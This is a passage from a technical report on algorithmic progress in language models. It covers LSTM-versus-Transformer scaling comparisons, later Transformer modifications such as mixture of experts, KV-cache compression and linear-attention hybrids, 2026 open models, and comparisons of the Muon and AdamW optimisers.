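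After attention comes a feed-forward layer, the multilayer perceptron of the names model at a larger size:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here the list for each token expands from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then shrinks back to 512. A residual connection around each of the two layers adds the layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. The LSTM updates its memory by addition in the same way, but from word to word instead of from layer to layer. In both cases, the addition gives the gradient a short path back. A normalisation step then rescales the numbers to a standard range.

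Attention alone ignores word order, because swapping two earlier tokens only swaps two terms of a sum. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a different pattern of sines and cosines for each position to the token's list of numbers. A learned table, as in the names model, worked almost equally well, scoring 25.7 BLEU against 25.8 for the sines and cosines.

The full translator had six such blocks to process the source sentence and six to generate the translation. Each block in the second group had an extra attention layer that used the first group's output. Most language models since then have used only the second group.

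### Parallel training and distant text

During training, the program has the whole text, so it can compute all the queries, keys and values at once and make every prediction in the same few matrix multiplications. An LSTM needs n sequential steps to read n tokens, whereas an attention layer needs a fixed number however long the text is. The difference disappears when the model generates text, because in both designs each new token depends on the one before it.

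The same property helps with distant context. In an LSTM, information from the first token passes through 999 updates before it can affect the thousandth, and each update can damage it. In a Transformer, it reaches the thousandth token in one attention step. The Transformer also keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, so its store grows with the text, while an LSTM has to summarize the text in a state of fixed size.

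The drawback of attention is that every token must be compared with every earlier one. For n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, the work grows as n²d in an attention layer and as nd² in a recurrent layer. With d = 512, these formulas give 1.3 million for attention and 13 million for recurrence on a 50-token sentence, but 34 billion for attention and 2.1 billion for recurrence on 8,192 tokens.

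### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on two standard translation tasks. The estimates of training compute are theirs:

| System | English–German BLEU | FLOP | English–French BLEU | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator, GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier group of models | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
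| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. The paper's abstract and table give its BLEU score for French as 41.8, but a sentence in the results section gives 41.0. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and the speed each GPU could sustain, rather than by counting operations, so the figures include time when an architecture leaves its chips partly idle. This is a reasonable measure of the computing resources used, but it mixes the Transformer's efficiency per operation with its suitability for parallel hardware.

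A year later, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, separated the effect of the architecture from that of the techniques introduced with it. They rearranged GNMT's LSTM layers and added multi-head attention between source and translation, normalisation inside each LSTM cell, and newer training methods. On English–German the improved LSTM model scored 28.49, against 27.94 for the big Transformer in their own set-up and 24.67 for the original GNMT, and it was also slightly ahead on French. It used about 10% fewer FLOP per sentence pair than the Transformer, but took 40 hours to train on 32 GPUs, against 48 hours on 16. For sentences of ordinary length, then, much of the gain in quality had come from techniques that also worked for LSTMs, while the Transformer's clear advantage was speed on parallel chips. The experiment does not show how much attention itself contributed,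 because the improved LSTM model used it too.

### LSTMs and Transformers at larger scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens. This is what one would expect if the LSTM's fixed-size state limited it, although the models were not matched for compute.

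*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared LSTMs and Transformers by compute, on speech. The models trained on up to 23,000 hours of recordings from home devices and learned to predict the next stretch of sound. The excess loss fell as C^−0.167 for the LSTMs and C^−0.197 for the Transformers, where C is compute, so halving it took about 63 times more compute for an LSTM and about 34 times more for a Transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes. With these slopes, though, the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer, as a multiple of the Transformer's own, grows about 1.5 times for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, so the Transformer eventually does better.

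### How much of the progress came from the Transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison for text and used it to explain Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate. The figures below come from the current version of the paper.

They trained three families of small models on web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four components changed back to roughly 2017 practice, and a single-layer LSTM. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each family they searched for the best learning rate at a range of sizes, then fitted a power law to the most efficient runs, assuming that no model could reach a loss below 1.9. The loss above that floor fell with training compute C as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer,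 C^−0.089 for the retro one and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Both targets are easy, since a loss of 5.3 means a typical probability of 1 in 200 for the correct token, and 4.4 means about 1 in 80. Extending the fitted lines gives an estimated gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on the trend for notable models in general, the estimate is 352 times. This last figure is for an early Transformer that divided its compute between parameters and data by the rule in use before Chinchilla.

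Single components mattered much less. In ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest effects came from placing the normalisation step before each layer instead of after it (a factor of 1.87) and from using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (1.67). A newer way of encoding position gave a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of under 5%. The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate effects. That product was 21.7 between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, compared with a measured factor of 7.9, and 3.55 between the retro and modern Transformers, compared with a measured 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines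 have improved.

These results, with estimates from other papers, give the following decomposition for 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so their shares of the total are calculated from their logarithms. The first two rows, both scale-dependent, make up 88%. Most of the last row is a factor of 2, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap might reflect better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

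For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives a gain of about 20 times over the decade, less than the 32 times Moore's law would have given. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of successive mixture-of-experts models grows about 63% a year, but against ordinary modern Transformers it does not grow, because they are always twice as efficient. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, draws on an earlier version of the paper that ran to 2025. In that version, the gain since 2017 was 21,400 times along the historical path of rising compute, but would have been 155 times if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

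### Weak points of the extrapolation

The main difficulty is how far the published fits are extrapolated. According to them, an LSTM would need roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to match a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²². The stricter of the two measured targets corresponds to about 10¹⁸ FLOP on the LSTM's line. The estimate therefore assumes that the LSTM's line stays straight for some seven orders of magnitude beyond the evidence, and the Transformer's for more than five.

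Small errors in slope produce large errors over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed only the slope beyond it, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also contradicted their measured losses, so the narrower range is fairer. In both cases, scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total. The confidence intervals on the fitted exponents are at most ±0.001, but they cover only the scatter of the points around each line. Estimates from different studies differ far more. The Chinchilla researchers found an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers, using different data and a different tokeniser, and the difference between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the gap between Transformer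 and LSTM.

The speech results point to a smaller gain. With the text exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in its compute, compared with 1.5 for speech. Over five and a half orders of magnitude, this difference alone changes the extrapolated gain by more than a factor of ten. The total also differs between versions of the paper: Gundlach and colleagues gave it as 6,930 in the abstract for a 2026 conference, twice the current figure.

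The LSTM may also have been weaker than it had to be. Gundlach and colleagues took most of its settings from earlier work on strong LSTMs. They removed dropout, a technique against overfitting, which lowered the loss of one small model from 6.5 to 5.9. An earlier search through eight variants, *LSTM* (2015), had convinced them that most variants add little. But they trained the LSTM with gradients running back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformers learned from all 128. They also used a single layer at every size. Two layers did worse in their tests, but Droppo and Elibol had found that the best LSTMs add a layer for every 256 units of width. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP would be unlikely to train a single-layer LSTM, so the line probably understates what large LSTMs could do. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search at every scale might improve the LSTM's slope, and point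 out that it took the field years to learn how to scale Transformers.

Testing on 128 tokens favours the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens in a 1,024-token context, and a 128-token test leaves out most of that range. The measured gap might have been wider with longer texts.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They judged from other work that most historical web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although one newer dataset reportedly gives a tenfold gain, and they left data out of the total. Some analysts think better data contributed more than architecture did. The row of scale-independent gains may also be wrong, because Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ in the other. If those results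 are right, the scale-dependent share is larger than 88%, and the Transformer's share of the total is smaller than 72%.

### A modern recurrent network

The LSTM in these comparisons is a design that was available in 2012. If nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers would presumably have gone on improving recurrent networks, and xLSTM shows roughly how far that could go. Pöppel and colleagues replaced the single number in each LSTM cell with a matrix:

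C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · v_t k_tᵀ

Here C_t is the matrix after step t, f_t and i_t are the forget and input gates, and k_t and v_t are a key and a value, as in the Transformer. The model reads a value back by multiplying the matrix by a query. It also allows gate values above 1, so that new content can displace old content more easily. The gates no longer depend on the previous step's hidden state, so the computation can run in parallel during training. The memory still has a fixed size, but it is much larger than a plain LSTM's.

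Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared this design with standard Transformers in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss for the same compute at every scale tested. These scales include the one at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the old LSTM was hundreds of times behind the Transformer, and the xLSTM result there was measured directly, without extrapolation. The recurrent layers need less compute, which allows a larger model for the same total. The advantage grew with context length. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM models produced their first token in 30% to 50% less time than Transformers of the same size.

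Not all recurrent networks therefore improve as slowly with scale as the old LSTM. The factor of 352 is measured against one fixed design, and the gain from attention over the best recurrent alternative could be far smaller, or negative, on this measure. However, xLSTM borrows the Transformer's residual connections, feed-forward layers, keys and values, so it might not exist in this form without the Transformer. The comparison also covers only the loss on web text and only Transformers without mixture-of-experts layers. Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and one of them is Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM.

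## Architecture: changes to the Transformer since 2017

Most developers kept the Transformer and replaced parts of it instead of returning to recurrence. Some replacements let a model reach the same loss with less compute, others make long inputs practical, and others keep very large training runs from failing.

### Mixture of experts

A dense Transformer uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and each token uses only a few:

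1. A small learned matrix, the router, turns the token's list of numbers into one score per expert.
2. The program picks the experts with the highest scores.
3. Each chosen expert processes the list as an ordinary feed-forward layer would.
4. The layer adds up the outputs, weighted by the scores. Many designs also have a shared expert, which every token uses.

The Russian company Yandex gave the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) 512 experts per layer. Each token uses ten of them and one shared expert, so only about 3 billion of the 80 billion parameters are active at a time. Compute depends mainly on the active parameters, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total. For a model with L layers and lists of D numbers, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, use the approximations

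total parameters ≈ (4 + 3μ) · D² · L

active parameters ≈ (4 + 3β) · D² · L

The 4 stands for the attention matrices. μ is the combined width of all experts divided by D, and β is the same ratio for the experts that one token uses. With μ = 22 and β = 3.33, the active share is 14/70, or 20%.

Without some form of balancing, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold the overused experts slow down the whole system. One remedy is an extra loss term that penalises uneven use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead adds a correction to each expert's score when choosing experts, and adjusts the correction after every training step according to that expert's load. The original score still determines how much each chosen expert contributes to the output. Yandex found that this method improved its benchmark results. For Kimi K3, a model from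 the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi (2026) calculated the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores, which removed a sensitive setting.

Studies that report a gain from mixture-of-experts models usually compare them with dense models trained on the same amount of data. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, with 16 billion parameters of which 2.5 billion are active per token, matched a dense model of 7 billion trained on the same number of tokens. But the DeepSeek model had more than twice as many parameters in total. Li and colleagues therefore compared models with equal total parameters, compute and data, training nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion.

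At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best mixture-of-experts model had 20% of its parameters active. Its loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute gain of roughly 1.4 times, smaller than the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature. Mixture-of-experts models did worse than the dense model when their active share was below about 15% or above about 48%.

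The mixture uses less compute per token, so it needed 4.6 times as much text to use up the same budget. To equalise the data, Li and colleagues trained the mixtures repeatedly on a smaller dataset, and these still had a lower loss than the dense models. They did less well on benchmarks. On MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter mixture scored 32.9% after training on fresh text and 24.6% after training on repeated text, while a dense model with 1.9 times the compute scored 31.3%. Fine-tuning reversed the order, putting the mixture trained on repeated text ahead.

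Today's large open models have only 3% to 5% of their parameters active, far below the 20% optimum. This may not be a mistake. Li and colleagues held total parameters fixed and tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, while a laboratory with trillions of tokens and plenty of memory may prefer to save compute. Another study they cite found that the best active share falls as models grow.

### Memory for long inputs

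When a Transformer generates text, the program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the chips' memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers for keys and as many for values in each. At two bytes per number, each token needs

32 × 4,096 × 2 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes 52 GB, almost four times as much as the model's parameters, and each user with such a text needs a separate cache.

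In multi-query attention, all 32 heads keep their own queries but share a single set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which, for example, every four heads share a set. Latent attention stores one short list per token and layer, from which learned matrices rebuild the keys and values. Applied to Llama 2 7B, these designs would need:

| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
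|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 524 kB | 52 GB |
| Latent attention, converted model | 164 kB | 16 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 sets | 131 kB | 13 GB |
| Multi-query | 16 kB | 1.6 GB |

The latent row comes from *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), which converted the already trained Llama 2 7B to latent attention. The average score on 16 tasks fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, but a rise from 3.2 to 22.1 on one summarisation task hid losses elsewhere, including drops of 9.6 and 5.7 points on the two code tasks. These results may not apply to models that use latent attention from the start of training, since they need no conversion.

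*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shrinks the cache further by storing fewer entries than there are tokens. Some layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens, and each query reads only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers compress more heavily, and each query reads all the entries. A window of uncompressed recent tokens preserves local detail. With one million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many FLOP per generated token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2.

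*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced a design in which several layers share one cache and each stored number takes four bits. The upper 20 of the 40 layers build their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip much of the upper half. The model therefore uses 8 billion active parameters to read input and 16 billion to write output, which suits agents that read far more than they write. Its long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens take 0.9 GB instead of about 390 GB.

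### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix S of fixed size, much like the memory of xLSTM, so the cost of each new token does not depend on the length of the text. Its weakness is overwriting. Suppose the state holds the value 5 under some key, and a later token writes 3 under the same key. Simple addition gives 8. The delta rule reads the old value first and adds only the difference:

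S_t = S_{t−1} + (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

If k_t has length 1, reading S_t with it gives exactly 3. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention uses this rule and also lets each row of the matrix fade at its own rate.

A fixed-size state must still lose some information from a long text, so developers combine linear and full attention layers. Yandex's model has 36 layers of delta attention and 12 of full attention, with one full attention layer after every three delta layers. Solar Open 2, a Korean model, uses the same ratio. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) estimates that the model handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of a design that uses full attention throughout. Yandex also tested delta attention against an older linear design with a single fading rate per head, using models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. With delta attention, the loss was about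 0.02 lower, and scores were 2 to 6 points higher on mathematics and 5 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These figures do not measure what is lost by replacing full attention.

### Retests in one code base

Developers usually test a new component against their own baseline, with settings that suit the component. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues instead rebuilt more than forty proposed changes in one code base, using models of about 220 million parameters. Many of the changes did not improve performance in these tests.

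Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained every version with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, and did not tune settings for individual changes. Across three baseline runs with different random starts, the average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by more than two, and seven fell in between. Some of the 19 would pass such a test by chance, and only two gains passed a stricter threshold. One of those two changes then failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

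The results are a little more positive than the paper's title suggests. All seven of the promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, the baseline was run only once at that size, so if that run scored low by chance, all seven changes would look better than they are.

Replacing the softmax in attention with a separate sigmoid for each score raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Comparisons based on loss alone, including most estimates of compute-equivalent gains, could miss a drop in accuracy like this.

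### Normalisation and residual connections

The 2017 Transformer rescaled its activations after each residual addition, whereas most later models rescale the input to each layer. Gundlach and colleagues found this change to be among the most valuable. The newer order does not rescale the direct path through the network. A mix of the two, with the newer order for attention and the old order for feed-forward layers, gained 0.7 points at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, its loss became meaningless in all three runs, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The old order lets the variance of the activations grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one.

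Query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys before their dot product, so that a few very large scores cannot dominate the softmax. Zhao and colleagues found that it added 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 3 billion. Qwen3, an open model family, uses it to keep training stable.

Newer designs also change the residual path itself. Hyper-connections widen it to several parallel copies and mix them at each layer:

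X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

Here X_l holds the copies, F_l is the layer, A_l combines the copies into its input, C_l distributes its output and B_l mixes the copies. If B_l lengthened the signal by 10% at every layer, the signal would be about 300 times too large after 60 layers. DeepSeek found that such networks often became unstable when they had many layers. In V4, it forces every entry of B_l to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so B_l can never lengthen the signal. The program imposes this by alternately dividing the columns and the rows by their sums, 20 times.

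Attention Residuals, another Moonshot design, address a different problem. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as dilution: an ordinary residual path adds every layer's output with equal weight, so each one becomes a smaller share of the sum as the network gets deeper. With Attention Residuals, the input to layer l is a weighted average of the earlier outputs v_i, which *Depth Memory* (2026) writes as

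a_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i, with α_{l,i} = softmax over i of (q_{l−1} · RMSNorm(v_i))

where q_{l−1} is a learned list of numbers and v_0 is the token's embedding. A cheaper version groups layers into blocks and attends to the sum of each block.

The evidence on Attention Residuals conflicts. Yandex tested the block version on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Loss fell by about 0.017, and scores rose by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.9 on English maths word problems. Zhao and colleagues measured score drops of 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion. Their training loss rose by 13%, far more than expected from a change that simply doesn't help, so their reimplementation or shared settings probably did not suit the method. They suggest that some designs help only at larger scale, citing DeepSeek-V3's use of hyper-connections. But DeepSeek describes its constrained hyper-connections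 as an upgrade to V3's conventional residual connections.

### Open models in 2026

Kimi K3 ranked first among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. DeepSeek reports that its V4.1-Flash, released in September, reasons about as well as K3. K3's parameter counts come from its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), and its layer layout comes from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

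| Model | Total parameters | Active | Attention | Residual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Delta attention, with latent attention about every fourth layer | Attention Residuals |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Compressed, partly sparse | Constrained hyper-connections |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | Compressed and sparse, shared across layers | Constrained hyper-connections |
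| Yandex's AliceAI | 80 billion | 3 billion | Delta attention, with full attention every fourth layer | Attention Residuals in blocks |

All four are mixtures of experts with a redesigned residual path and attention that needs less compute, but Moonshot and DeepSeek changed the attention and residual path in different ways. No published experiment compares their designs at equal compute. Moonshot puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2, but that figure also includes the effect of changes to the data and the training recipe.

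Yandex isolated more of the effects. It trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule, and kept each change when it added the next:

| Configuration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with the Qwen3-Next architecture | 63.03 |
| New data | 66.95 |
| New architecture | 68.61 |
| New hyperparameters | 69.12 |

The new architecture added 1.66 points, less than half of what the new data added. It helped most with programming and academic questions, and the mathematics average fell slightly. The baseline was already a modern hybrid, so these figures measure roughly a year's refinement. The order of the steps might affect each one's share of the gain, and Yandex ran each configuration only once.

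Such ablations are unusual. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 reports on open models and found 73 claims of a new architectural or training idea. Only 19 came with a comparison at matched model size, data and tokens. Another 20 had a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 had none. Language models classified the claims, so the exact counts are uncertain. In the reference code, Qwen3's attention differs from that of Meta's Llama mainly by query-key normalisation, which adds two lines and changes two others. Such a small change can matter, but comparing the complete models cannot show how much, because their data and training also differ.

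### What a feasible run is worth

Some changes leave the loss at small scale alone and only allow a large run to finish. When Yandex raised the learning rate to the value its small experiments predicted, the outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly and the loss spiked. The smaller models had not shown the problem. The remedy was an extra penalty on large outputs, which for each token is proportional to

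(log Σ_j exp(x_j))²

where x_j are the numbers that the expert layer produces. The logarithm is close to the largest x_j, so the penalty acts mainly on large positive outliers. Benchmark scores did not fall.

A change that mainly makes training more stable has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 at any scale where the old design also trains. Where the old design fails, the gain looks infinite. Both figures are misleading, because a developer without the penalty would have found some other way to train. Yandex had an alternative that was also stable, an extra normalisation step combined with Attention Residuals, but it slowed training by about 5%. Compared with that alternative, the penalty saves about 5% of training time. It is therefore more useful to compare a change with the best result a developer could get without it on the same total budget, including failed runs. If half of all runs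 fail midway and have to restart, the average finished model takes 1.5 times as much compute as one clean run, so a change that prevents the failures has a gain of 1.5.

A fair comparison of long-context architectures fixes the memory and the price per answer, and measures scores as the text gets longer. With 40 GB of memory for the cache, DeepSeek's first model could hold about 100,000 tokens, while V4.1-Flash can easily hold the million it supports. A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that all core improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and Chinchilla's rule, together gave probably less than a 10-fold improvement. Its author, who claims no expertise in the subject, lists long-context methods separately as probably very important but gives no number for them.

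Stability can be tested without full-size training runs. Yandex reproduced the instability of its full-size model in one with fewer layers but the same width and number of active experts, and compared remedies there. Most ablations shrink a model in every dimension, which can remove the failure that a stabilising change prevents.

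## Training method: optimisers, schedules and model size

Two developers can train the same architecture on the same text and get models of different quality if one uses a better rule for updating the parameters, a better learning rate, or a model size better suited to the budget.

### Three update rules

After each batch, a group of examples whose gradients the program averages, the optimiser moves the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum keeps a decaying sum m of past gradients g and steps against it:

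m_t = β m_{t−1} + g_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η m_t

Stochastic gradient descent is stochastic because it estimates the gradient from a random batch instead of the whole dataset. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, a gradient that stays the same builds up to ten times its size, while one that changes sign at every step mostly cancels out.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

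m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η m_t / (√v_t + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the full rule corrects both averages for starting at zero. If a gradient is steady, the step is about η whether the gradient is 100 or 0.01. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, also shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step (weight decay).

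Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024, works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength, its singular value. In the factorisation M = UΣVᵀ, the matrices U and V hold the patterns and Σ holds the strengths. Muon averages the gradient matrices G and then discards the strengths:

M_t = β M_{t−1} + (1 − β) G_t

W_t = W_{t−1} − η UVᵀ

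The rules differ most when the gradient is badly scaled, meaning much larger in some directions than in others. Take a two-by-two weight matrix whose gradient is the same at every step (semicolons separate the rows):

G = [101, 99; 99, 101] = 100 · [1, 1; 1, 1] + 1 · [1, −1; −1, 1]

SGD moves the weights 100 times as far along the strong pattern as along the weak one. A learning rate low enough to avoid overshooting along the strong pattern barely moves the weights along the weak one. Adam divides each gradient entry by its typical size, so its update is [1, 1; 1, 1], and the weak pattern disappears. Muon's update is [1, 0; 0, 1], which contains equal amounts of both patterns. Adam does correct bad scaling that affects individual entries. For the gradient [100, 0; 0, 1], its update is the same as Muon's.

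An exact factorisation at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates it. In the version that Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, the program scales M to a standard size and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

In the example, the singular values of G are 200 and 2. The scaling changes them to 1.00 and 0.01, and after five rounds both are about 0.70. Developers use Muon for the matrices inside attention and feed-forward layers, and AdamW for embeddings and most other parameters.

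### Learning rates and batches

A schedule changes the learning rate during a run. The rate usually rises from near zero during a warm-up, because early training is unstable, and falls towards the end, so that the noise of individual batches averages out. Cosine decay lowers it along half a cosine wave, so the developer has to fix the length of the run in advance. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) uses a schedule that holds the rate constant after the warm-up and lowers it only in a final phase.

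A larger batch lets more chips work in parallel and gives a less noisy gradient. The variance of an SGD update is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so keeping the variance constant requires doubling the learning rate when the batch size quadruples. Beyond a critical batch size, the extra examples add little to each step and are mostly wasted.

### Optimisers compared

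In most comparisons of optimisers, the researchers who proposed the new method also tuned the old one. The AlgoPerf competition avoided this by having its organisers run every entry. Entrants could change the training algorithm but not the model. The organisers used identical hardware and timed how long each entry took to reach a fixed validation score on eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. In the main division, each entry specified one range of settings for all the tasks, and the organisers tried five settings drawn from it.

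Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analysed about 4,000 of these runs in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. Distributed Shampoo won the main division, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a variant of AdamW. Shampoo rescales whole matrices using running statistics of their rows and columns, and without the running averages its update is the same as Muon's. Schedule-Free AdamW won the division that allowed no tuning, training about 8% faster than that division's baseline. No entry reached the target on every task. Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the best entry. The averages are rough because they count an entry that missed its target as finishing at the time limit.

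Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models, of 18 and 34 million parameters, and two image classifiers. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser on each task, then trained the best setting with five random starts. When both optimisers trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, by 4.8% and 7.0% on the language models and by more on the image classifiers. When both had the same training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW was ahead on language by 7.0% and 3.4% in average validation loss over the run. Muon's optimiser step took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW.

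The time penalty is little evidence about large runs, because the program orthogonalises each matrix once per update, however many tokens are in the batch. These language models were trained on only 4,096 tokens per update, compared with 25 million in NVIDIA's runs. The result about tuning is more general. With a single setting drawn at random from the 23, the average loss over a run was 13.7% worse than the best for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With five settings to choose from, the figures were 1.7% and 0.4%.

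In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss about as much as doubling the training data. With the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, AdamW reached a loss of 2.943 and Muon 2.895. With eight times as much text, AdamW reached 2.801 and Muon 2.738. AdamW's loss therefore fell by about 0.047 per doubling of the data, roughly equal to Muon's initial lead of 0.048, and that lead widened to 0.063 with the larger amount of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also puts Muon's compute-equivalent gain at about 2. On a small language model, *IMU-1* (2026) found that a set of architectural changes lowered the training loss by 0.047, and that switching from AdamW to a variant of Muon then lowered it by another 0.094.

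The largest controlled test is NVIDIA's. Khona and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 5 × 10²² FLOP. To keep the comparison fair, they matched the typical size of the updates across optimisers. Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW at the same batch size and stayed stable as the batch grew, while AdamW deteriorated. Benchmark scores were less uniform:

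| Average score | 30B model, AdamW | 30B model, Muon | 72B model, AdamW | 72B model, Muon with double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Programming | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

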